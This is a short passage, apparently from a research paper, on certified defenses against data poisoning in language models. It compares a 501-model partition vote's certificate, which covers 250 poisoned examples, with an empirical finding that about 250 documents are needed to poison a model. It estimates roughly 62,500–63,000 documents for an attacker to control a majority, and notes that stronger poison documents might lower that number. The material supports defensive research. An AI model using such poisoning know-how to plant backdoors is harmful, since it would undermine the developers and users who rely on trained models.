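The gap could be especially wide for a partition vote, whose certificate counts a model as lost after one poisoned example. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. If each of the 501 models in a vote also needed 250, an attacker would have to place about 63,000 in the right parts of the training data to control a majority, while the certificate would cover only 250 in total.

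The estimate of 62,500 assumes that attacks will keep working as they have so far. Souly and colleagues did not test models as small as those in the vote, and they did not look for the most effective documents. An attacker might find documents that can each control a small model on their own, and the defender could then rely only on the certified 250.
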